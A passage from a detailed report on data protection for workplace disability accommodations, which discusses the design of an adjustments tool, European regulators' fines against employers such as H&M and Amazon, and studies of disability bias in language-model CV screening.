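| Day 4, after the agreement | The decision | The same, plus the decision and dates | The two adjustments, with start and review dates | An encrypted record |
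| Day 34 | The decision | Her name, the category, the adjustments and dates | The two adjustments and dates | An encrypted record; no fault-log entries from day 1 |
| After the adjustments end | The decision, if she keeps it | Nothing | Nothing | An encrypted compliance record, which only a legal officer can open |

Occupational health holds no information at any stage because the employee never needed an appointment. The vendor's column applies only if the employer keeps the encryption key. If the vendor has the key, it can read whatever the coordinator can. Many commercial products work that way because the vendor's support staff need to see faults.

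The coordinator, the manager and the legal officer all work for the same controller. Dividing access among them limits gossip and retaliation, but it does not reduce the employer's legal duties. If the clerk asks for a copy of her data, the employer still has to gather it from every place it is stored.

The outcome would be more complicated if she had chosen captions. *Accessibility Considerations in the Development of an AI Action Plan* points out that when one person in a video call uses transcription, the software transcribes everyone. Captions that appear on screen and then vanish would meet her need without creating a record of what her colleagues said. If she needs to reread the discussion later, the software has to save a transcript, and the employer has to deal with her colleagues' data as well as hers.

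### A deletion request

Eight months later the clerk moves to a team with short meetings. She no longer needs the adjustments and asks the employer to delete everything it holds about her request. The employer normally has one month to respond.

Her original wording has already been deleted. The coordinator deletes the delivery record and, under Article 19, tells the manager and the vendor to delete their copies, including the manager's emails and calendar notes. Engineers can seldom remove a single record from a backup, so the employer lets each backup expire after 35 days and keeps a list of the deleted records' random numbers. If it restores a backup, it uses the list to delete those records again.

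The employer keeps the compliance record, because the right to erasure has an exception for data necessary for legal claims. In its reply, the employer must explain that it is relying on this exception, and it should tell her when it will delete the record. Her contribution to the company-wide counts also stays, provided the counts really are anonymous.

Suppose the employer had instead trained a model on the requests of workers who gave explicit consent, and she was one of them. She can withdraw her consent and have her entry deleted from the training set. If the model isn't anonymous, her rights also extend to it, according to the CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026). The CNIL recommends telling people whether a reply concerns the training data, the model or both, since an employer could otherwise tell a worker it had deleted her data while the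 model continued to output it.

The CNIL accepts that the cost of retraining matters. In one of its examples, a public figure wants to be removed from a large language model trained on public sources, and the developer may in principle refuse because retraining is so expensive. In another, an insurer's model reveals the financial settlement of a customer's claim, and the insurer must in principle find a solution. A small model trained on accommodation requests is much closer to the insurer's, and retraining it is so cheap that the employer has little excuse for refusing.

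A vendor that pools requests from many employers may retrain only every few months. The GDPR allows the vendor to extend the one-month limit by two months for complex or numerous requests, if it tells the person. It could therefore hold a request that arrives on 10 January for a retraining on 31 March, but not for one in June. The CNIL suggests filtering the model's output in the meantime. It prefers a general rule that blocks personal data over a list of people who have asked for deletion, because blocking particular people changes the output in ways that may help an attacker identify them.

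The employer first has to find the clerk's entry, which is difficult if it removed the names before training. The CNIL does not require a developer to keep identifying data just to make deletion possible, but the developer must let people supply something that identifies them. One option is for the clerk's laptop to show her a random code as a receipt when she agrees to training. The training set contains the same code with no name beside it, so she can identify her entry without the employer keeping a list that links names to codes. If she loses the receipt, she may be unable to withdraw, and the consent form has to warn her about that.

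### Three ways to produce the suggestions

The matching program the clerk used follows rules people wrote. The employer could instead use a general language model with retrieval, where software searches a set of documents and passes the best matches to the model along with the worker's sentence. Or it could fine-tune an existing model by training it further on the employer's own 600 past requests.

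| | Rules without training | General language model with retrieval | Model fine-tuned on staff records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff data needed to build it | None | None, if the documents contain only general advice | Hundreds of requests, many with health data |
| Staff data needed for each suggestion | A task and a difficulty | The worker's sentence | The worker's sentence |
| Where data can leak | Stored requests | Stored requests, prompts and the provider's logs | Stored requests, prompts, logs and the model itself |
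| Deleting one worker's data | Delete the record | Delete the record and any copy among the documents | Delete the record and retrain |
| Usefulness | Good for common needs, poor with unusual wording | Good with unusual wording, but may invent an adjustment or ignore a stated limit | Familiar with what this employer has granted, but weak on rare needs |

The CNIL says developers must prefer a method without machine learning if it serves the purpose, and must justify any use of deep learning. In a separate checklist, the CNIL (2026) tells them to document why they need any machine learning they use. This guidance is not legislation, but it follows closely from the necessity test. The CNIL also wants developers to apply minimisation with particular rigour to special-category data.

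Fine-tuning is the easiest option to reject. Without valid explicit consent from each worker, it probably has no Article 9 exception, and the model would be the most exposed of the three. It may also not be very useful, because past records show what managers agreed to rather than what workers needed. If managers routinely turned down home working, a model trained on their decisions would learn not to suggest it.

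The employer needs a test to choose between the other two. The CNIL recommends a pilot study and accepts fictitious data for it. It also suggests an ethics committee with some seats for employees, and a panel of disabled workers could fill that role here. Suppose the panel writes 100 invented requests, and the rules produce at least one usable suggestion for 82 of them, against 91 for the language model. With about 200 real requests a year, the rules would fail 36 times and the language model 18 times. When the rules fail, the screen could read "no match, would you like to talk to someone?" One coordinator can manage the resulting three phone calls a month, so on those figures this employer does not need a language model.

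The argument for the language model is that some people would rather describe a difficulty to software than to a person. But the requests that the rules can't handle are likely to be unusual, and so the most revealing. An employer that wants the model as a fallback should therefore run it on the laptop or on its own isolated server, rather than send those requests to an outside provider.

If the tool does use a language model, the retrieval documents should contain general advice on adjustments and never past requests, because one worker's words can otherwise appear in another's suggestions. The CNIL notes that people can exercise their rights fairly easily over retrieval documents, unlike over a model's parameters, and that whoever added the documents must respond. Taheri and colleagues also propose checking, before any suggestion appears, whether it conflicts with something the person has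 said they can't do.

The employer should also consider how the developer trained the model. Jambert and De Cicco (2025), in *The EDPB Consistency Opinion 28/2024 on AI models*, explain that an organisation deploying someone else's model should make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer trained it unlawfully, at least if the model still contains personal data. An employer can't inspect a commercial model's training data, so it can probably do little more than ask for the developer's documentation and look for regulators' decisions against the company. The report on language models that the EDPB commissioned from Isabel Barberá includes three worked risk assessments, including one for an assistant that manages travel and schedules. They are useful examples for the employer's impact assessment, although the report states that it does not replace one.

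### Small teams

The payroll team has six people. As soon as the manager announces a break every 45 minutes and starts sending decisions in writing, everybody will wonder who asked for the changes. Database controls cannot prevent this, because the adjustments themselves reveal that someone asked for them.

The best remedy is often to give the adjustment to the whole team. Breaks and written decisions help most people, and the manager can introduce them as a new way of running meetings without mentioning anyone. If the team adopts them permanently, the coordinator may not need the clerk's name in the delivery record. This doesn't work for adjustments such as an exemption from night shifts, which is visible on the rota and which the employer can hardly extend to everyone. In such cases the worker should choose what her colleagues hear, and she should know before she accepts the adjustment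 that they will probably notice.

Small numbers also weaken the anonymity of the counts used to improve the tool. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, a person is identifiable if someone can distinguish them from others in a given context in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. The EDPB tests data against three criteria, No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. Data that pass all three are safely anonymous, and data that fail any of them need further analysis.

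Suppose the employer publishes monthly totals by department and hides any figure below ten. Finance shows 11 requests in May and 12 in June, and one person joined in June. Both totals are above the threshold, but anyone who compares them will suspect that the newcomer made the extra request. A table showing that all 12 people in the archive use screen magnification doesn't isolate anyone, but it still reveals something about each of them. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the EDPB's inference criterion is met only if the data allow no specific and meaningful inference.

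The employer can't assume that nobody would bother to do the subtraction. According to Slaughter and May, the draft cautions controllers against relying on a lack of motivation to identify people, because motives are hard to demonstrate and can change. Annual company-wide totals, rounded to the nearest five, are much safer but less informative. With 200 requests a year, some rare needs will round to zero, and the person who maintains the tool would have to learn about those by talking to disabled workers who are willing to help.

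### Free text

Suppose 60 of the year's 200 requests mention a condition, and the filter catches 90% of them. Six still get through, and other requests reveal a condition without naming it. The filter also flags some text that doesn't mention a condition, and would surely flag a wheelchair user's complaint about a depression in the floor by the lift. It reduces how much health data the employer holds, but the employer must still protect the whole store as health data.

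Some people want to name their condition, and software that blocked the word would be patronising and a poor service. The filter therefore prompts the worker to choose whether to keep the word, and never deletes it automatically. Whatever the worker sends goes to the coordinator, and the manager's screen has no field for it.

The staff who handle requests may be a bigger privacy risk than the workers who make them. In a notes field, a coordinator might write "sounds like ADHD?", a guess about a worker's health that didn't come from the worker and that the worker may never see. Replacing the field with a short list of reasons for each decision would prevent this. It would also make the record less detailed, and a refusal that depended on a particular fact may need a sentence of explanation. The employer could allow free text only for refusals and show the worker all of it.

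These safeguards don't cover email, and many workers will email the coordinator directly and include their diagnosis. The coordinator can enter the need in the tool and delete the message, but has to remember to do this several times a month.

### Evidence for a discrimination claim

Deleting the clerk's wording after 30 days protects her if no dispute arises. If the employer had refused her request, the deletion could damage her case, because she needs to establish what she asked for and what the employer knew to show that it failed to accommodate her. The employer needs evidence too, because under Article 10 of Directive 2000/78, once a worker has established facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none.

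Time limits for discrimination claims vary widely. A worker in France has five years from discovering the discrimination, while some other countries allow only months. A single European retention period would be too long in one country or too short in another.

One answer is to keep different records depending on the outcome. If the employer grants and delivers the adjustment, a claim is unlikely, and the short compliance record should be enough. If the employer refuses or delays, it moves the worker's original wording into the locked record until the time limit for a claim passes. Once anyone threatens a claim, automatic deletion stops for that file, because an employer that lets evidence expire after a complaint will look as if it destroyed the evidence. The software can do this with a status field.

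This saves less than it might seem to, because if this employer refused requests in whole or in part as often as those in the TUC's British poll (55%), it would have to lock away the original wording of about 330 of its 600 requests. Data protection authorities also distrust records that an organisation keeps just in case. An employer that wants to keep five years of health data on hundreds of people should have to explain why the need, the decision and the reason alone would not be enough evidence.

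When the employer decides on a request, the tool sends the worker a dated copy of the request and the decision, so she has evidence for a claim even if the employer has kept nothing. Article 18 of the GDPR also lets her require the employer to keep data that it no longer needs but that she needs for a legal claim. Few people know about this right, so the tool should mention it when it notifies a worker that her data are about to be deleted.

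## Regulators' investigations of employers and hiring tools

Regulators have fined employers for keeping the kind of notes on workers' health that the adjustments tool leaves out. Team leaders at a German service centre run by the clothing retailer H&M kept such notes for years, and in 2020 the company received one of the highest GDPR fines for the treatment of staff.

### Notes on illness at H&M

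From at least 2014, team leaders in Nuremberg held a "Welcome Back Talk" with workers returning from holiday or sick leave, even after a short absence. In many cases they wrote down symptoms and diagnoses. Some also recorded family problems and religious beliefs learned in casual conversation. They stored the notes permanently on a network drive, where up to 50 other managers could read some of them. Management combined the notes with detailed records of each person's performance and used the resulting profiles in employment decisions.

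The notes were discovered in October 2019, when a configuration error made the drive accessible to everyone at H&M for several hours. The Hamburg data protection authority, which is responsible for the company, learned of it from the press. It ordered H&M to freeze the drive, received about 60 gigabytes of data and questioned many witnesses. It fined the company €35,258,707.95, according to its press release, which the EDPB republished as *Hamburg Commissioner Fines H&M 35.3 Million Euro for Data Protection Violations* (2020).

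The authority listed no GDPR articles in that press release. The facts conflict most plainly with data minimisation, storage limitation and Article 9's ban on using health data. They also raise a problem with purpose limitation. A talk after sick leave can be a good way to find out whether a worker needs an adjustment, and she may well have mentioned her diagnosis for that reason, but her answer ended up in a profile.

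H&M apologised and offered €2,500 to each affected worker who had been there for at least a month. JD Supra's *Fashion retailer's service center illegally surveilled employees* says this response considerably reduced the fine. The fine was less than 0.2% of the group's annual turnover of €21.9 billion, whereas the 4% maximum would have been about €876 million.

The technology was a shared drive. If an employer connected an AI office assistant to such a drive today, anyone with access could ask it which colleagues had been depressed.

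### Sick-leave scores in Cyprus

The Bradford factor is a formula for scoring a worker's absences, usually over a year:

score = S² × D

S is the number of separate spells of absence and D is the total number of days absent. Because the formula squares S, ten days off can produce very different scores depending on how many spells they are split into.

| Absences in the year | S | D | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
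| One absence of ten days | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Two absences of five days | 2 | 10 | 40 |
| Five absences of two days | 5 | 10 | 250 |
| Ten single days | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |

If an employer reviews everyone who scores more than 200, a worker with migraine is reviewed after her sixth single day off (216 points), while a colleague with one long illness is reviewed only after 201 days away. The formula thus penalises people with recurring conditions such as migraine, epilepsy and Crohn's disease, and people whose treatment requires repeated single days off.

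Three companies in the Louis Group, a Cypriot travel and aviation business, scored 818 employees in this way with an automated tool. They reasoned that short, frequent and unplanned absences disrupt a company more than long ones. This is often true, because a supervisor can arrange cover for a planned operation but not for a sudden migraine.

The employees' trade union complained to the Cypriot data protection commissioner. She found that even the date and frequency of an identifiable person's sick leave are special-category data. She also found that the companies had breached Article 6(1), because they had not shown that their legitimate interest outweighed the employees' interests, and Article 9, because no exception applied. The impact assessment they submitted during the investigation did not persuade her. She consulted other European authorities, and the 25 that replied agreed with her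 that the scoring had no legal basis. The EDPB's *The Cypriot Supervisory Authority banned the processing of an automated tool* (2020) gives the fines as €70,000, €10,000 and €2,000, which together come to about €100 per employee. The commissioner also ordered the companies to stop the scoring and delete the data.

She then investigated the Electricity Authority of Cyprus, which had adopted the same system in 2011 after noticing that its staff were taking more sick leave. She fined it €40,000 in March 2021. The Cyprus Mail's *EAC fined €40,000 by personal data commissioner* (2021) reports that the decision also referred to people's right not to be subject to significant decisions based on automated profiling. The GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *Electricity Authority of Cyprus* lists breaches of the same provisions, Articles 6(1) and 9(2).

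The commissioner accepted that an employer may supervise how often employees are off sick and check their medical certificates. The exact boundary between lawful supervision and unlawful scoring is unclear. Using software to rank all 818 employees is unlawful, but a manager who notices six absences and asks whether anything would help is probably acting lawfully.

An employer might try to make the formula fairer by leaving out disability-related absences. Suppose a worker has 12 single-day absences for migraine and one three-day absence for flu in a year. Her score is 13² × 15, or 2,535, and without the migraine days it is 3. But the software can leave those days out only if somebody has labelled each one with its cause, so the fairer score requires more health data.

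### Delivery riders in Italy

Foodinho runs the Glovo delivery service in Italy, and the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, has fined it twice. In 2021 the Garante fined it €2.6 million. According to JD Supra, Foodinho had not adequately explained how it managed orders automatically, had not ensured that its algorithm rated riders accurately, and had given them no proper way to challenge the results. It had not carried out an impact assessment either.

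A Milan court annulled that fine, and the Garante appealed to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest civil court. In September 2023 that court accepted two of the Garante's grounds and sent the case back, as *Sanzioni privacy e poteri del giudice* explains. Freshfields' *Italian Supreme Court clarifies guidelines for quantifying GDPR sanctions* (2023) concludes that an Italian court may set a new amount for a GDPR fine as well as annul it.

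By then the Garante was investigating Foodinho again. In October 2022 a rider, Sebastian Galassi, had died in a road accident in Florence while making a delivery for Foodinho. The press reported that the company then disconnected his account. The company told the inspectors that an employee had disconnected it by hand to stop anyone else from using it, and that the system had sent Galassi the standard deactivation message by mistake. The list of permitted reasons for disabling an account did not include death, so the reason was recorded as "other". The adjustments tool also uses a short list of reasons, and it needs a person to handle cases nobody foresaw.

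The Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024) sets out what the inspectors learned about the "excellence score" that Foodinho gave each rider. It had four components, which in Florence had these weights:

| Component | Weight in Florence |
|---|---|
| Orders delivered | 45% |
| Customer ratings | 33% |
| Work in high-demand hours, generally Saturday and Sunday evenings | 17% |
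| Booked shifts for which the rider did not appear | 5% |

The score covered the last 28 days on which the rider had used the platform, with recent days counting more. Foodinho then rescaled the scores within each city. If the lowest score in a city was 4 and the highest was 5, the lowest became 0 and the highest stayed at 5.

None of the components is based on health. A week off sick does not necessarily lower the score, because only days of use count. But a rider whose fatigue limits her to short shifts will deliver fewer orders, and if her fatigue is worst in the evenings, she will also miss high-demand hours. Orders delivered and high-demand hours together make up 62% of the score. Stretching the scale then makes a small shortfall much larger.

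Other parts of the system used health information directly. Foodinho could block an account over a medical check or a work accident, and for accidents it recorded the circumstances and the prognosis. It kept riders' data, including location data, for up to ten years after the data had served their purpose, and it still held the documents of people whose accounts it had closed in 2016. Several of its teams, including finance, and at least 231 agents at outside call centres could open a live map of riders' positions.

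The second fine was €5 million and concerned about 35,000 riders. The GDPR Enforcement Tracker, a public database of fines, lists breaches of more than a dozen provisions, including minimisation, accuracy and storage limitation in Article 5, as well as Article 9(2)(b), Article 22(3) on human review of automated decisions, Article 25 and Article 35. Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* reports that the regulator also ordered the company to have trained staff check the algorithm's decisions, stop the app from tracking location when it runs in the background, and prevent discriminatory use of customer ratings. The last order matters to a rider with a speech impairment, whom some customers may rate badly for reasons unrelated to the delivery.

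### Amazon's warehouse scanners

Amazon France Logistique runs Amazon's large warehouses in France. In 2019 it had 6,200 warehouse workers and 21,000 temporary ones, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*. The workers carry scanners that assign them tasks and record every item they handle. Amazon used the records to calculate each person's productivity, quality of work and periods of inactivity.

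After press reports, the CNIL inspected two Amazon warehouses and the company's offices in November 2019. It also received complaints from employees. On 27 December 2023, it fined the company €32 million. The CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) explains that three indicators breached Article 6 because Amazon could not base them on its legitimate interests. The "Stow Machine Gun" indicator flagged an item scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. The other two recorded scanner inactivity of ten minutes or more ("idle time") and of one to ten minutes ("latency"). In the CNIL's view, a worker might have to justify any pause.

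Amazon had also breached the minimisation principle by keeping all data and indicators on every worker for 31 days. Supervisors can use live data to help a struggling worker or move people to a busier task. The CNIL thought weekly totals could supply anything else needed for those purposes and for appraisals, training and planning. The remaining breaches concerned the information given to temporary workers and visitors (Articles 12 and 13) and the security of the surveillance cameras (Article 32), for which several people shared one account with a weak password.

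Amazon appealed to the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, which cut the fine to €15 million on 23 December 2025. ACA-Europe's *Overview of the months of December 2025 and January*, a digest of national rulings, reports that the court found the measures of work sequence and downtime compatible with Article 6, since they did not exceed what Amazon's legitimate interests required or unduly infringe workers' privacy or their right to healthy and safe working conditions. But the court upheld the CNIL's finding on the 31 days.

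BCLP's *Employee monitoring lessons from CNIL's €32m fine against Amazon France Logistique* (2024) reports that after the fine, Amazon said it had disabled the 1.25-second indicator and raised the threshold for idle time from 10 to 30 minutes. The court therefore approved closer monitoring than Amazon said it was doing by then.

### Why the regulator and the court disagreed

The CNIL and the Council of State both asked whether the indicators were necessary for Amazon's legitimate interests and whether the workers' interests outweighed Amazon's. The CNIL compared each indicator with the information Amazon already had. Supervisors could see many other measures in real time, so it considered the three indicators very intrusive for the little they added. The Council of State looked mainly at what each indicator did. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse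 monitoring* quotes the court's finding that the 1.25-second signal served to identify handling and storage errors, and reports that the signal did not pressure anyone to work at a particular speed.

The result therefore depends partly on the starting point. An indicator that looks useful in a warehouse with no other way to notice a misplaced item would almost always look dispensable in one that already has dozens of indicators. The experiments on data minimisation ran into a similar difficulty, because the value of one attribute depends on which others the model has. Employers should state in their necessity assessment what they are comparing the new measure with. The CNIL's starting point seems better for workers, who experience the system as a whole, although it could oddly allow an employer with very little monitoring to add an indicator that a heavily monitored workplace may not.

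The CNIL and the court also disagreed about what was recorded as latency. The CNIL described it as any interruption of one to ten minutes during the tasks concerned. According to PPC Land, the court understood it as inactivity just before and after scheduled breaks. If a worker with Crohn's disease went to the toilet six times a shift, for five minutes each time, 21 shifts would produce 126 entries under the CNIL's description but perhaps hardly any under the court's. A manager who saw 126 short interruptions could easily ask about her health, so the employer should establish what triggers an entry before it argues about necessity.

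The regulator and the court agreed on retention. Article 5(2) requires the controller to show that it complies, and Amazon could not show why it needed each indicator for 31 days. The court called this serious negligence. An employer may therefore be entitled to generate an alert but still break the law by keeping it. An alert meant to correct a misplaced item is no longer needed for that purpose once somebody has moved the item.

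Despite the judgment, an authority in another EU country could still take the CNIL's view of the indicators, because the court saw no need to refer questions to the Court of Justice.

### UK audits of recruitment tools

The most direct evidence on AI in hiring comes from the United Kingdom, whose data protection law is separate from the EU's but closely resembles it. In November 2024 the UK regulator, the ICO, published the results of its audits of companies that develop or supply AI tools for finding, screening and selecting job applicants. The companies took part voluntarily and received almost 300 recommendations.

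The ICO found that some tools collected far more information than they needed and kept it indefinitely, building databases of potential candidates without their knowledge. Some let recruiters filter out people with certain protected characteristics. Others guessed applicants' gender or ethnicity, sometimes from only a name. The ICO also found that some suppliers called themselves processors when they were acting as controllers.

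The ICO's audits led to recommendations and no fines. Companies that volunteer for an audit may also be more careful than those that don't. But the ICO examined the tools without waiting for a complaint, and few applicants could have known enough to make one.

### Decisions of 2025 and 2026

A dismissal ruling by Spain's Supreme Court on 22 December 2025 bears closely on staff health data. ACA-Europe reports that an employer may dismiss a worker whom the occupational health service has declared unfit because of a new disability only if the service's report explains her specific limitations, rather than her illnesses, or how those limitations affect her duties. The employer must also have made reasonable adjustments or offered her another suitable post, unless the burden would be excessive.

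The data protection cases were mostly about ordinary surveillance and security. In April 2026, a Slovenian company had to pay €71,474 for secretly monitoring everything its staff did on work computers, according to Holzhofer's *71.474 Euro Bußgeld gegen RIEDL PRECISION* (2026). In France, the CNIL sanctioned 16 organisations in 2025 for unlawful video surveillance, according to GRC Report's *France’s Data Protection Authority Reports €486.8 Million in Fines During 2025*. The Garante fined Techpartner, an Italian company, €25,500 on 20 October 2026 in a case about a worker's right of access and company email accounts. The EDPB's *Italian DPA fines a company EUR 25 500 over employee access rights* lists breaches of Articles 5, 12 and 15.

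The law firm DWF (2026) reports that the CNIL sanctioned France Travail, the French public employment service, for poor data security. In early 2024, attackers had got into its systems through accounts belonging to Cap emploi, a network that helps disabled people find work. A trained model was not the deciding issue in any of these decisions.

### Where the safeguards failed

| Case | Purpose or legal basis | Quantity | Retention | Access | Technology |
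|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H&M | Illness notes used in employment decisions | Diagnoses, family matters, beliefs | Permanent | Up to 50 managers, briefly the whole company | Shared drive |
| Louis Group and Electricity Authority | No legal basis for the scores | Not the main issue | Not the main issue | Not the main issue | Fixed formula |
| Foodinho, 2024 | No valid basis for some of the processing | Location, even with the app in the background | Up to ten years | Live map open to outside call centres | Weighted score, face recognition |
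| Amazon, after the appeal | No remaining breach | Every indicator for every worker | 31 days | Shared camera account | Timers and thresholds |
| UK audits of hiring tools | Hidden databases of candidates | More than the tools needed | Indefinite | Not the main issue | Machine learning |

Problems with purpose or legal basis, excessive data collection and excessive retention each appear in four of the table's five rows. Excessive retention is probably the easiest to prevent, since setting a deletion date takes little effort. Access problems made the H&M case public and worsened others, but they would have done less harm if the employers had held less data.

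The H&M case centred on purpose, but the breaches listed against the Cypriot employers, Amazon and, in 2024, Foodinho do not include Article 5(1)(b), the purpose limitation principle. This is probably because these employers collected the data for the disputed use, or could plausibly say so. An authority can then more easily show that the use had no legal basis, or that the data were excessive, than that the purpose had changed. The change of purpose would be much clearer if an employer trained an absence model on old accommodation requests.

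Of the five EU employers or groups in these cases, only Foodinho clearly used machine learning, to check riders' identity by face recognition until July 2022. Its method of assigning orders may also have used machine learning, but its excellence score is a weighted sum that can be calculated by hand. The cases are therefore good evidence of how employers mishandle health-adjacent data, but they provide almost no evidence about membership inference or data extraction.

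### Why published fines are a biased sample

All these EU cases began with something people could see: a drive became accessible to the wrong people, a union objected to a formula, a dead man received a message, and warehouse workers talked to journalists. A rejected applicant doesn't see the score that ruled her out, or that a gap in her CV lowered it. Hiring tools may therefore be missing from the list of fines either because they comply or because nobody has noticed their violations.

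Authorities also keep many decisions private. The CNIL's 2025 sanctions included 78 fines, three penalty payments and two warnings, of which it made only ten public, according to its *Sanctions and corrective measures*. Published decisions are unlikely to be typical, because authorities tend to name a company when the breach is serious or the lesson is useful to others.

The number of fines also varies by country. Of the 3,059 fines in the GDPR Enforcement Tracker, 543 come from Italy and 47 from Cyprus, which has about a million inhabitants. These numbers probably reflect how each authority works and what it publishes at least as much as how employers behave. Only 213 of the listed fines, or 7%, concern employment. Workers who depend on an employer for their income have good reason not to report it, particularly if the complaint would reveal a disability they have not disclosed.

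The cases also take years to finish. The CNIL inspected Amazon's warehouses in 2019, and the appeal ended six years later. At that pace, a complaint made today about a workplace chatbot that disclosed somebody's illness might not produce a final judgment until the early 2030s. Most of the systems described here date from before employers gave their staff chatbots.

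## Testing for disability bias without over-collecting

An employer that uses a model to shortlist job applicants cannot show that the model treats disabled applicants fairly unless somebody knows which applicants are disabled. But data minimisation weighs against collecting that information, because a hiring decision seldom requires it. Suppose the employer with 2,000 staff receives 1,000 applications a year and buys a screening tool. It would hold less health data if it didn't ask about disability, but it could then turn down disabled applicants for years without noticing. Asking every applicant would create a list of disabled applicants alongside a system that ranks them.

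### Evidence of bias in hiring models

In *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) took a computer science student's CV and added a leadership award, a scholarship, a panel appearance and a membership, all related to disability. They then asked GPT-4 to rank the longer CV against the original for a real research job. The longer CV should have won every time because the additions were achievements, but it won only 15 of 60 trials.

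| Disability named in the longer CV | Wins out of 10, standard GPT-4 | Wins out of 10, customised GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Autism | 0 | 3 |
| Deafness | 1 | 9 |
| Depression | 2 | 2 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 | 5 |
| Blindness | 5 | 8 |
| "Disability" in general | 5 | 10 |

In one explanation, GPT-4 described the research of the candidate with cerebral palsy as narrow, although both CVs described the same research. Extra awards unrelated to disability did not lower a CV's ranking. The customised version had instructions to value inclusion and avoid ableist bias. These instructions greatly helped Deaf candidates but did not help candidates with depression. The figures for each disability are rough because the experiment used only one CV and one job, and GPT-4 did not rank identical CVs as tied in three of ten trials.

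Answers on a diversity form can cause similar harm. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, had five small models choose among three candidates who differed only in how they answered a question about disability. All five models favoured the candidate who answered "no". Two favoured a candidate who declined to answer over one who answered "yes", while GPT-4o mini did the reverse, so applicants can't rely on silence to protect them. Forcing a choice between equal candidates probably exaggerates the effect, but the employer should still keep the form away from the screening model.

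A larger study with newer models found a smaller penalty. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) gave 29 models pairs of CVs for 177 US occupations. Each CV stated whether the candidate reported a disability. Twenty of the models had been instruction-tuned, meaning they were trained further to work as assistants. On average, these 20 chose disabled candidates 6% less often than equally qualified others, or about 48 times in 100 when the two were otherwise equal. In earlier experiments with human employers, disabled applicants received 41% fewer positive responses. A model might therefore discriminate less than the recruiter it replaces, although choosing between two CVs is a different task from deciding whom to call back.

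The average also conceals differences between models, some of which favoured disabled candidates. Wang and colleagues found that the disability penalty was more than twice as large in tuned models as in their raw versions. Tuning added a further penalty for disabled candidates whose CVs listed no work experience. The commercial models they tested, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are no longer current. An employer therefore has to test the tool it uses.

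Testing should cover the text a system writes about candidates as well as its rankings. *ABLEIST* (2025) audited six models across 2,820 hiring scenarios for subtler harms in the text, such as treating a disabled candidate as a token or an inspiration. These harms increased sharply for disabled candidates who were also marginalised by gender or caste.

### How equality law and data protection law fit together

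In a UK example from Binns and Kirkham, an employer uses AI to score video interviews, and one applicant has a speech impairment. The system may wrongly score her as a weak candidate because of her speech. Equality law forbids the employer to disadvantage her without justification, but allows it to treat her more favourably, for instance by discounting the score. UK law is unusual here because the protection runs in only one direction. An employer generally may not favour women over men, but it may favour disabled people over others, and the duty to make adjustments sometimes requires it to.

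But the system has to know about her impairment to discount the score. Binns and Kirkham distinguish between using disability data to test a model and using it as an input to a decision. Several Article 9 exceptions could cover testing, but if software alone makes a significant decision based on the same data, Article 22(4) of the GDPR leaves only explicit consent and substantial public interest. Consent is doubtful when a potential employer asks for it, and the UK's public-interest ground for equality monitoring excludes decisions about particular people.

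The employer could then have to choose between risking indirect discrimination by leaving the impairment out and risking a data protection breach by including it. Binns and Kirkham accept that some AI systems may be impossible to use lawfully for this reason. They partly welcome that, because a statistical correction can give the false impression that the underlying problem has been fixed. The employer can often avoid the choice by having a person conduct the interview.

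They also reject data protection as an excuse for not testing. The GDPR gives employers a way to handle disability data safely, so they can less easily claim that checking their systems would be an unreasonable burden. Careless handling may itself be discriminatory, since some disabled people have particular reason to worry about who sees the data.

### Why selection rates rarely settle the question

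Most fairness tests compare a model's results for two groups. This comparison is already crude for gender or ethnicity, and disability is an even more varied category. A blind applicant, an applicant with depression and an applicant who uses a wheelchair may share no trait that affects a screening tool's results. The tool could favour one and penalise another without changing the group's average. Many disabled people don't disclose their disability, and some conditions come and go. Equality law also requires employers to make the adjustment each disabled applicant needs, and a group average can't measure whether they have done so.

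The numbers are a further problem. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 applicants disclose a disability. The tool selects six of them (12%) and 190 of the other 950 (20%), a gap of eight percentage points. The usual approximate 95% interval for such a gap is

(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

where p₁ and n₁ are the selection rate and number of people in the disclosing group, and p₂ and n₂ are those for everyone else. The square root comes to 4.8 points, so the interval runs from about −1 to 17 points. The data are compatible with serious discrimination and also with a slight preference for disabled applicants.

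If the tool had selected both groups at a rate of 20%, about ten of the 50 would have been shortlisted, four more than actually were. But a tool with that rate for everyone would still pick six or fewer of the 50 about one time in ten, by chance. Even a clear gap would not prove bias, because the two groups may differ in experience or in the jobs they applied for.

The employer would need about 2,800 applicants, or nearly three years of applications, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of eight percentage points. If the tool selected disabled applicants 6% less often, like the average model in the study by Wang and colleagues, the selection rates would be 18.8% for disabled applicants and 20% for others. Detecting that difference would require about 175,000 applicants.

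Under-reporting makes a gap even harder to detect. Suppose another 100 applicants are disabled but don't say so, and the tool selects 12 of them. If all 150 had disclosed, the employer would be comparing 18 of 150 (12%) with 178 of 850 (21%), a difference with an interval of roughly 3 to 15 points. The same decisions would then be fairly strong evidence of a gap, but the employer can't demand that disclosure.

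Breaking the figures down by type of disability soon leaves groups too small to test reliably for bias. If five of the 50 are blind, even a tool that selects blind people at a rate of 20% would select none of them about a third of the time by chance.

### The AI Act's exception for bias testing

The AI Act has an exception for this conflict. Article 10(5) originally allowed the provider of a high-risk AI system, normally the company that develops and sells it, to use special-category data to detect and correct bias. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) explains that systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates are on the Act's high-risk list. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, deleted Article 10(5) and moved the exception to a new Article 4a, with the same six conditions. The GDPR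 still applies, so anyone using the exception also needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR.

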